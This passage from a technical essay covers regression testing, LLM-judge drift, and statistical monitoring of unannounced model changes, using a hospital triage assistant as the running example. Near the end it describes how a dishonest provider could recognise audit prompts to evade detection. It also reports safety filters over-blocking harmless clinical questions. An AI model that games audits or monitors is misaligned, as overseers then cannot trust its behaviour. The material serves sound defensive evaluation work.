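The hospital's assistant would fail such a test almost every time. The explanation beside a flag can change between two runs of the same model, and a new model will word nearly all the explanations differently, including the ones it improves. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues at IBM Japan (2025) start from the usual definition, that an application should return the same answer before and after a change of model, and then question whether tools built for that comparison suit language models. If an update set off 900 alarms about wording, people would probably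 miss the one about chest pain.

### Toxic comments and five versions of GPT-3.5

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024; first appeared in 2023) adapted regression testing to language models accessed through an API. It built on studies of online image-recognition services and on Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4 snapshots.

In one study, researchers had five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label 1,000 comments from Civil Comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic at temperature zero. They treated each pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten updates, and tried four prompts on each.

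Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations of update, prompt and data set, and 70% of those falls exceeded 5 percentage points. The table shows results on Civil Comments for one of the updates. OpenAI's customers could not avoid this update for long because the older model was due for retirement.

| Prompt | `text-davinci-003` | `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 86.2% | 68.8% |
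| Short instruction after the text | 81.4% | 51.8% |
| Detailed instruction | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 93.3% | 82.0% |

The best prompt for the old model was not the best for the new one. Another update raised accuracy on Civil Comments by an average of 12 points and lowered it on GitHub by 17.

Accuracy is a poor measure on Civil Comments, since only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, more than any model in the study. But Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1, a measure that gives no credit for ignoring the toxic comments.

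Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. On GitHub, 90% of these new errors concerned toxic discussions, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. The hospital's equivalent would be an update whose new errors fall mostly on urgent messages. For 64% of the errors, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7, so most were not close calls.

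Ma and colleagues conclude that regression testing has to change in three respects:

1. **The notion of correctness.** One failed test normally indicates a bug, but single answers from a language model change too often for that. A test should cover a slice, such as all toxic comments about politics, and fail when the slice's score drops by more than a set amount.
2. **Brittle prompts.** The same update can help one prompt and harm another, so developers need to keep and test versions of the prompt as well as the model.
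3. **Non-determinism.** A test can pass and fail with nothing changed, which programmers call flakiness, so the verdict needs statistics.

The figures come from old models and would probably be lower today. The argument for slices is sound for a toxicity filter, which everybody expects to make some mistakes. The hospital also needs separate rules for the individual messages that a new model must not miss.

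### Building the suite

A test suite for the assistant needs several kinds of messages, because each reveals different faults.

| Part of the suite | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Representative messages | A random draw from last year's post | A lower overall score |
| Rare cases with severe harm | "Dad keeps dropping his cup and his smile looks odd" | A missed stroke |
| Past incidents | A message that the assistant once missed | The return of a repaired fault |
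| Reworded variants | The same symptoms with typing errors, or from a daughter | New sensitivity to wording |
| Extra messages from subgroups | Messages in Polish | A loss that the average hides |

Clinicians have to collect or write the rare cases, since a random draw will contain few of them. Those cases cannot count towards the estimated miss rate, because the suite does not include them at the rate they occur in real use. To test a past incident, the suite needs the recorded guideline and lookup results as well as the message.

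Small subgroups need extra test messages because they barely affect the overall score. If 40 of 2,000 test messages are in Polish, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% on those messages lowers the overall score by 0.2 points. Adding 400 Polish messages would make the fall visible if the hospital reports accuracy on Polish messages separately. The hospital should choose a few important subgroups beforehand, because if it checks 20 independent groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

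Each message also needs several runs on both the old and the new model.

### A check for each kind of output

An identical-text test treats every part of a reply alike. The hospital can choose a stricter or looser check for each part.

| Output | Check | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A value from a fixed set | Exact comparison of that field | The flag is "urgent" |
| A structured reply | A schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types | The reply has a flag, a department and an explanation |
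| An action or program code | Running it in a test environment | The message appears in a test copy of the nurse's queue |
| Text with firm limits | A property that every acceptable text has | The explanation names no drug that is missing from the record |
| Text whose quality matters | A human grade | A clinician finds the explanation sound |
| The same, in large numbers | A model judge | A second model applies the clinicians' criteria |

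The checks in the first four rows always give the same verdict on the same output, and they cost almost nothing to run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author report on testing agents, recommends such deterministic checks wherever possible. Ueno and colleagues also list measures of word overlap, such as ROUGE and BLEU, for summaries and other generated text. These measures are risky here because outputs with opposite meanings can share most of their words. For example, "The pain is cardiac" and "The pain is not cardiac" share four words out of five.

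Testing only an agent's final answer may not be enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that repeated runs can also differ in their tool calls. If the assistant must look up a patient's medication before it judges a message about dizziness, the test should check for the lookup as well as the flag.

### When the grader is also a model

A model judge makes mistakes of its own, which mix with the assistant's. Suppose that 95% of the assistant's explanations are sound, and that the judge passes 90% of sound explanations and 10% of unsound ones. The pass rate is

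$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86.0\%.$$

The hospital then replaces the assistant's model, and only 90% of the new explanations are sound. It has also moved to a newer judge, which passes 95% of sound explanations and still 10% of unsound ones:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 86.5\%.$$

The score has risen by half a point, but the explanations have become worse.

A judge model's verdicts can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdict varied on 10 of the 50 prompts, although the same model won overall every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1 was 86% consistent with itself, while different judges agreed on only 76% of items. Switching judges would therefore introduce more disagreement than rerunning the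 same one.

Most LLM judges are less stable on harder material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges and found an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and 0.911 on the more difficult JudgeBench. Changing the order of the two answers reversed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, became steadier on the harder set. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges also often give the higher score to an answer that they reject in a direct comparison.

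Replacing the judge can distort results more than this variation does. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, although many developers assume that a newer judge is stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote specific reasons for each one. Changing the version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of this turnover also occurs when the same version scores the proposals twice, but the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points.

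Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that judge upgrades are not interchangeable. They add that running one judge several times helps little when its errors are correlated, as they will be if it makes the same error about an explanation every time.

To deal with this, the hospital can pin the judge to a snapshot and keep its instructions fixed. It should also log which version produced each reply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called one judge through the alias `jev-latest`, and its main runs did not record which version the alias pointed to.

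It can also calibrate the judge against clinicians' grades. If the judge passes a share $s$ of sound explanations and a share $f$ of unsound ones, the true share of sound explanations, $q$, follows from the observed pass rate $r$:

$$q = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.860-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 95\%$ before the update and $(0.865-0.10)/(0.95-0.10) = 90\%$ after it, so the decline becomes visible. The clinicians have to grade some explanations from each model, because a judge may be more likely to pass explanations written in the new model's style.

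When a judge's snapshot is retired, the hospital can have the new judge re-grade stored outputs from the old assistant, so that the same judge grades both assistants. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled items to detect changes in the judge. An update to the assistant cannot affect these items, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge replaces the old one. The audit checks first whether the judge still distinguishes good items from bad ones, then whether it ranks them in a different order, and finally whether it has only become stricter or more lenient. A judge that gives everything the same score is unusable. If the order has changed, the team has to re-score the old items, but recalibration can repair a uniform shift. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their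 data, so other teams should treat them as a starting point.

### A release decision

The hospital writes its rules before it tests a new model. It runs 1,000 representative messages five times on each model, and a message counts as correctly sorted if the model chooses the right department in at least three of the five runs. The hospital also names 40 cases that the assistant must never miss and runs each 60 times.

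Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts, which the hospital adopts for its statistical rules. A result passes if its whole confidence interval is on the right side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and is "inconclusive" if the interval includes the limit. This margin for uncertainty does not apply to the named cases.

| Rule | Result, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
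| Sorting accuracy is at most 1 point lower than before | 2.0 points higher (0.3 to 3.7) | Pass |
| At most 4% of messages are newly wrong | 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) | Inconclusive |
| No misses on the named cases | One overdose message missed on 2 of 60 runs | Fail |

The new model has the better average, but the hospital doesn't release it. An engineer clarifies the prompt's instruction on overdoses. This creates a new configuration, so the engineer reruns all the tests. Suppose the named cases now pass and the other results stay the same.

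The second rule is still undecided, so the hospital needs more data. Repeating the same 1,000 messages would help little, so the hospital tests 2,000 different ones and finds 84 new failures among all 3,000. That is 2.8%, with an interval from 2.3% to 3.5%, so the model passes. The hospital must plan this second stage in advance. Each 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly falling below the limit, so two planned checks carry a combined risk of at most about 5%.

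Even with zero tolerance, the test can overlook rare failures. Sixty runs have a 95% chance of revealing a case that the assistant misses on one run in 20, but only a 45% chance if it misses the case on one run in 100. The named cases also become less informative each time somebody edits the prompt to pass them. The whole procedure shows only that the new model is an acceptable replacement. Supporting the claim of fewer than 1 miss per 1,000 still requires about 3,000 fresh urgent messages without a miss.

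### What agent tests detect and what they cost

The assistant's runs are short and cheap, but an agent may take dozens of steps per run. Bhardwaj estimates that testing an agent on 50 scenarios, with 100 runs each at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change.

Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the old agent almost always succeeds and the team wants to detect a fall to 90%, each success is about 0.9 times as likely under the fall as without it. After 22 successes in a row, the likelihood ratio is $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$. The test then ends with a pass, because the ratio is below 0.105, the stopping limit for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall.

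Bhardwaj's experiments also stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, which cut the cost per check from $0.29 to $0.06. But the agents succeeded on every run, so the experiments don't show how well the method detects a real fall in the success rate. The report's 86% detection rate is for a different method, which compares features such as the length and structure of a run and detects changes in behaviour, whether or not they are harmful. The report's claim of testing at zero cost relies on stored runs, which, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, can't reveal a regression in a new version.

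Regression tests can also use fewer tasks to reduce token use. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by whether a coding agent solved them before, then chooses those on which the agent's actions were most typical of each group. With 10% of the tasks, the median error in the estimated success rate stayed below 5%, and token use across six runs fell from 3.44 billion to 345 million. This is useful for a daily check on the average success rate. But typical tasks are the wrong choice for finding rare failures, and the hospital should never drop its named cases to save money.

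Developers can use recorded runs to test the software around a model without calling the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model call, tool call and routing decision, so a developer can replay the model's recorded reply and run a new version of the tool on it. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent should have sold about $1,000 worth of shares, but its tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test fails with the old tool and passes once the tool has a limit.

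The tests detected the fault in all six incidents and accepted all six repairs, with no fees for model calls. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the models, so the result shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of detection rates in practice. In the hospital, such a test could replay a reply that the portal once failed to read.

To test a new model, the hospital would run it live but give it the recorded lookup results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay and compares the new model's conclusions with the old model's. Mock replay becomes difficult when the new model requests a lookup that the old one never made, because the record contains no result to return.

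### Shadow traffic, gradual rollout and rollback

After a new model passes the release tests, the hospital can run it on real messages without affecting patients. With shadow traffic, the portal sends each message to both models, acts only on the old model's flag and stores the new model's flag for comparison. Clinicians can concentrate on the messages where the flags differ, but they should also review a sample of the rest, because both models may miss the same emergency. The hospital has to pay for both models during this period. It also has to block the new model from taking any action, or patients could receive two appointments.

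At 500 messages a day, four weeks of shadow traffic would include about 280 urgent ones. If the new model misses none of them, this supports an upper limit of about 1 in 90 on its rate of missed urgent messages. The messages are at least real, and they can be reused in later tests with their clinician-checked labels.

In a gradual rollout, the new model handles a small share of real work, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. At 5%, it would receive about seven urgent messages in two weeks. Even if it missed one urgent message in ten, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no misses in that time. A small rollout works well for revealing timeouts and unreadable replies, but it can't show that the miss rate is low, so a nurse should still read every message the new model handles at this stage.

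Rollback means returning to the old configuration when something goes wrong. It requires the old prompt and portal code as well as the old model name, and the hospital should practise it before the rollout begins. Rollback is possible only until the vendor retires the old model. OpenAI's standard API refuses requests for a model after shutdown, and the company advises customers to compare both models on representative requests before they switch. If a vendor gives 60 days' notice and the hospital spends 50 of them on tests and rollout, it has ten days left in which to roll back. After that, it needs either another model it has already tested or enough nurses to read everything.

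The tools that hold the tests can also be withdrawn. OpenAI announced on 3 June that it will shut down its evaluation product, Evals, on 30 November 2026, including the dashboard, API and graders. It has made Evals read-only and recommends moving to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Reusable prompts stored with OpenAI have the same shutdown date. The hospital should therefore keep its messages, labels, prompts, raw outputs and grading instructions in its own files, in formats that any tool can read.

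### Why a passing suite can still miss a fault

A test suite can only catch faults in what it tests. Anthropic's tests missed the bug that appeared in sessions left idle for an hour, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. In the hospital, the labels may also be out of date because the triage guideline has changed, or a faulty judge may pass every explanation.

The software that handles a model's replies is often poorly tested too. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agent systems. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that depend on a model's output. The researchers then made small deliberate changes (mutants) to this code, and the tests detected 34% of them. The results ranged from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

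Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that writes tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the systems, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Of 250 past bugs, it detected 43 and missed 207, while the best competing tool detected 2.

A test built from one incident can miss faults that appear only with other inputs. Chawla and Koul created 192 mutants of their repaired tools, and their tests detected 51. No test based on the same recordings could have detected 110 of the undetected mutants, because each recording contains only one input. The remaining 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected mutants allowed the recorded unsafe action.

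The hospital can check its own suite in the same way, by deleting the chest-pain rule from the prompt, or cutting off the last sentence of every message, and seeing whether the tests fail. If they still pass without the chest-pain rule, either the model does not need the rule or the suite contains no message that depends on it. A clinician can then try to write such a message. Bhardwaj proposes similar mutations of prompts, tools and models, but cautions that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that tests which catch these artificial faults also catch real ones.

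## Detecting changes the vendor has not announced

Teams run regression tests when they know something has changed. The hospital knows when it edits its own prompt, but the vendor can alter the serving stack beneath a pinned snapshot without telling anyone. The hospital can then detect the change only from the assistant's answers, which vary even when nothing has changed. If the assistant flagged a test message last week but doesn't flag it today, the vendor may have changed something, or the model may have sampled the less likely of two answers.

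A caller needs many answers to tell whether a configuration has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the general problem as a comparison of two distributions. A configuration gives each prompt a distribution of possible answers. Call the old distribution $P$ and the current one $Q$. The caller collects a sample from each and tests whether $P = Q$. The test doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so the hospital can use messages that no clinician has labelled.

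### Comparing two samples

The usual test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and keep them and all the settings fixed.
2. Send each prompt several times and store the answers as a baseline.
3. Later, send the same prompts again and store the new answers.
4. Calculate a distance between the two samples.
5. Mix the old and new answers to each prompt, deal them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this about a thousand times.

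The p-value is the share of these random deals that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the week an answer came from makes no difference, so the real distance should look like those from the random deals. A small p-value is therefore evidence of a change.

Suppose the hospital sends the assistant the same borderline message ten times a week, and it answers "urgent" nine times in the baseline week and five times this week. If the 20 answers were split randomly between the two weeks, the counts would differ by four or more 14% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance. With 20 runs a week and the same proportions, the counts would be 18 and 10, and a difference of eight or more would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time.

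### Measuring the distance between texts

Flags are easy to count, but two explanations of a flag are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues compare texts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Theirs, $k$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With $y, y'$ drawn from $P$ and $z, z'$ from $Q$, the distance is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

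Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if answers from different weeks resemble each other as much as answers from the same week do.

The researchers asked open-weight models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations per snippet. The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed weights or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

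In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, even though the test accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and on the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

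Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, turned such a comparison into a continuous service called Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It compares this "fingerprint" with the baseline by energy distance, which for each prompt is

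$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X, X'$ are old replies and $Y, Y'$ new ones. It adds the results for all prompts and obtains a p-value by random dealing.

In controlled trials, the researchers changed a model on their own server while the monitor ran hourly. At the next fingerprint, the monitor detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, a change of inference program, and a reduction from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. These trials cover the main kinds of change, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

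Stability Monitor also followed several providers of the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, which developed the model, showed no change, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. Another provider, Parasail, set off an alarm by switching hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The company confirmed the switch.

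A much simpler measure can work if there is enough text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features such as word count and emotional tone using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts nearly always detected when one sample had 3% more texts from a different model than the other. With 22,000, it usually detected a difference of 2%, but never one of 1%.

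The same test detected an altered system prompt. The researchers added a sentence to Llama 3's instructions that told it to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." The model's individual book reviews still looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the tone was clearly more negative. A version with "brightest and happiest" also made the reviews more negative, an effect a hospital could hardly predict from reading the prompt.

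### Tests that use a single token

Thousands of texts are too many for a check that runs every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open-weight models. At GPT-4.1 prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for 100 algebra questions at the same sampling rate.

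The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply, so the causes remain unknown.

Where log probabilities are unavailable, users can still detect model changes with prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts "border inputs". The model's answers to them vary even at temperature zero, but a tiny change in the model can make it choose the same token every time. The paper's method, B3IT, finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

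Sending each of five border inputs three times distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 23 days of monitoring, B3IT found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, according to its public changelog.

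*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different options. The test needs neither log probabilities nor near-ties. Five such prompts, asked 50 times each, distinguished 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, from one another with few errors. The method combines the five p-values so that one very unusual result can be enough to indicate a different model. These trials replaced the whole model, which is easier to detect than a fault in the serving stack.

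| Method | Requests in one check | What the interface must provide | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 200 to 250 | Text | Under $1 per check |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Text | Not reported |
| Multiple-choice prompts | 250 | Text | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, after building a baseline |
| B3IT | 15 | A very low temperature and a visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly |
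| Log probability tracking | 1 an hour, pooled over many hours | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year |

### False alarms

If the hospital runs a test at the 5% level every day and nothing changes, it should expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year. The false alarms may cluster, because every test uses the same baseline and an unusual baseline makes many later samples look different. Staff who investigate 18 false alarms will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

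The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the hospital would raise an alarm only when a day's p-value is below $0.05/365$, or about 0.00014. Each test would then need at least 7,300 random deals, because 1,000 deals cannot produce a p-value that small. This correction also treats each day separately, so it could miss a change that appears every day but is too slight to stand out on any one day.

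Sequential tests accumulate the evidence instead. Suppose the hospital sends one borderline message a day, which the assistant flagged as urgent on 90% of a large number of baseline runs, and wants to notice a fall to 50%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A "routine" answer is five times as likely after the fall as before it ($0.5/0.1$), so it multiplies the score by 5. An "urgent" answer multiplies it by $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

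$$0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the hospital continues. If the rate does fall to 50%, the score typically reaches 20 in about six days.

The score usually shrinks while nothing is wrong, so after a quiet month a real change would take weeks to bring it back up. The hospital could start a new score each month and raise the alarm level to 240. Each of the year's twelve scores would then have a 1-in-240 risk of a false alarm, which keeps the yearly risk at 5%. The hospital could also shorten the delay by sending more messages a day.

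Stability Monitor uses the same principle to combine the p-values of successive fingerprints. Other monitors set a strict threshold. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change in log probabilities only if the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. B3IT's monitoring counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days. A four-day wait is sensible for a survey of providers, but the hospital would receive about 40 urgent messages in that time.

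### From an alarm to a regression test

A sensitive monitor detects many changes that do not matter. One step of fine-tuning is unlikely to affect how the assistant handles chest pain, and Parasail's hardware switch may not have harmed anyone. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance they measured between models and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks ($R^2 = 0.39$). A large distance can also mean that two poor models make different mistakes.

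*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares scores for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, instead of the whole text, which ties the test more closely to harm. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the next ones, and its winnings serve as the sequential score. The user can also set a tolerance, so that only a larger shift should trigger an alarm. With no tolerance, the test detected nearly 80% of even the slightest changes in models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, using up to 2,000 samples and keeping false alarms below 5%. It is not designed to detect isolated changes, such as a fault that affects only messages about strokes.

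The hospital should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run its regression suite. It could first repeat the check from another machine and confirm that its own prompt and software are unchanged, while a nurse reads every message. It then runs the named cases and the representative messages and compares the results with stored ones, because it can no longer call the old configuration. If the results are worse, clinicians also need to reread the messages received since the last clean check. With daily checks that is about 500 messages, but a slight change may have begun weeks before the alarm.

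After an alarm, Stability Monitor automatically makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline. The hospital should change the baseline only after the suite passes, or later checks could treat a harmful change as normal. If alarms come as often as they did with DeepInfra, this procedure becomes unworkable and the hospital would do better to change providers.

### Changes that a monitor can miss

A fault that affects a small share of requests is hard to detect from outside. At the start of Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. At that rate, a check of 250 requests would include two misrouted requests on average and none 13% of the time, and two odd answers would rarely stand out. The shift in the distribution of outputs is proportional to the share of affected requests, and the sample size needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square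 of its size. Detecting a fault in 0.8% of requests therefore takes roughly 15,000 times as many requests as detecting the same fault in all traffic.

The hospital should spread its test requests over the day and across several sessions, because sticky routing can keep one session on good servers. The requests should use the same account and region as the portal. Night-time and daytime samples also need separate baselines, because server load can alter the answers.

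The cheapest methods depend on features that vendors are withdrawing. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter in 2025, only 23% of working endpoints returned log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log probabilities nor the custom temperature that B3IT needs. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues could not monitor two models on Amazon Bedrock because the interface hid the first tokens. Hospitals that use such models have to sample ordinary text, which costs more and is less sensitive to small changes.

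A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the proper model. The letter "x" sent every hour is easy to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this tactic among the ways to defeat an audit, along with randomly substituting another model for some requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

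The hospital can make its checks harder to single out by sending invented messages that resemble patients' through the portal. It can also monitor how many real messages the assistant flags, since the provider cannot single those out as tests. Suppose the assistant normally flags 20 messages a day, or 140 a week. Chance alone gives the weekly total a standard deviation of about 12, so a drop of 35 would be noticeable within a week. But a week with fewer infections could cause the same drop, and a few missed strokes would not be noticeable in the total.

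## Checks around the model that limit what a wrong output can do

Release tests can miss rare failures and monitors can miss small changes, so the hospital has to expect the assistant to sometimes label an emergency "routine". *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, a literature review, describes a test in which GPT-4 sorted 150 simulated messages from kidney patients and underestimated the urgency of 1% to 4% of them. Current models probably do better, but the hospital's limit is 0.1% of urgent messages.

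Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making the strongest assurance claim about simple, conventional software around the learned component. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which combines a radar with control laws derived from vehicle dynamics. Engineers can assure it thoroughly for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, regardless of how the car's main software classifies the object ahead. However, it may brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision.

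The hospital's equivalent could be a timer that shows a nurse every message left unread for two hours. An engineer can verify the timer without knowing anything about the model. It limits the wait after each miss, provided that a nurse is on duty, but it doesn't reduce the number of misses. Two hours is too long for a stroke patient to wait, so the hospital needs other checks.

| Check | In the hospital | What it stops | What it lets through |
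|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Messages in untested languages go to a nurse | Inputs that software can recognise as outside the tested range | An unusual message that looks ordinary |
| Constrained format | The reply must be one of three labels | Unreadable replies | A valid label that is wrong |
| Rule-based validator | "Chest pain" always raises a flag | Misses that a rule describes | Symptoms that no rule mentions |
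| Permission limit | The assistant can add a flag but cannot close a message | Actions outside its task, whatever the cause | A missing or mistaken flag |
| Safe default | Without a valid label within 60 seconds, the message goes to a nurse | Timeouts, refusals and crashes | A punctual but wrong "routine" |
| Human review | A nurse reads the unflagged messages | Mistakes that the nurse recognises | Mistakes that the nurse makes too |
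| Reversible action | A nurse can move any message to the top of the queue | Lasting harm from mistakes found in time | Mistakes that nobody finds |

### Formats, rules and filters

Serving software can enforce a format by giving zero probability to every token that would break it before each draw. In the earlier example with three labels, a format that permits only "urgent" and "routine" raises the probability of "routine" from 0.24 to 0.27. Every reply now fits the format, but some that would have been "unclear" become "routine". The hospital should therefore keep "unclear" as a permitted label and send those messages to a nurse.

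Ordinary software can check some outputs much more thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if a model writes a program, a separate verifier could prove it correct or return a counterexample so that the model can try again. Triage has no such verifier, and a rule can only look for signs of trouble. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based check on deliberately difficult cases. About 27% of its blocks were wrong, and it let 31% of real violations through. Its error rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

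A rule that looks for "chest pain" would also flag "no chest pain since Tuesday" and would miss "elephant on my chest". If the hospital lets rules add flags but never remove them, a bad rule wastes nurses' time but does not remove a correct flag.

Some developers use a small classifier to screen inputs before they reach the main model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that one such filter, Llama-Guard, wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and another, ShieldGemma, 1.3%. At 500 harmless messages a day, Llama-Guard would wrongly block about 32 and ShieldGemma about 6. Sensitive words make wrong blocks more likely. A classifier in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions that contained them. A message about an overdose contains many such words, so blocked messages, like those the vendor's model refuses, have to go to a nurse.

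A low rejection rate does not show that a check works. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that reviews answers to patients. The system blocked only 0.2% to 1.3% of those answers, but its reported success relies on its own risk scores.

Checks also take time and raise false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several checks on agents that act through a physical or simulated body. On harmless tasks, most of the checks made the agent slower, and in the worst case it took 20 times as long as normal. Reported false-alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 26.8%. The check that interfered least let the agent complete 59.2% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% without any check. In the hospital, a slow check could use up the 60 seconds before the safe default applies.

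### Safe defaults and human review

A system can have a safe default only if it has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differ, the lights turn red and the trains stop.

The hospital's safe state is to have a nurse read the message, which takes more staff time than showing a red light. A day-long outage would send all 500 messages to nurses. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* notes that American safety-net practices are often short of support staff for initial triage. Those practices might have nobody to take over.

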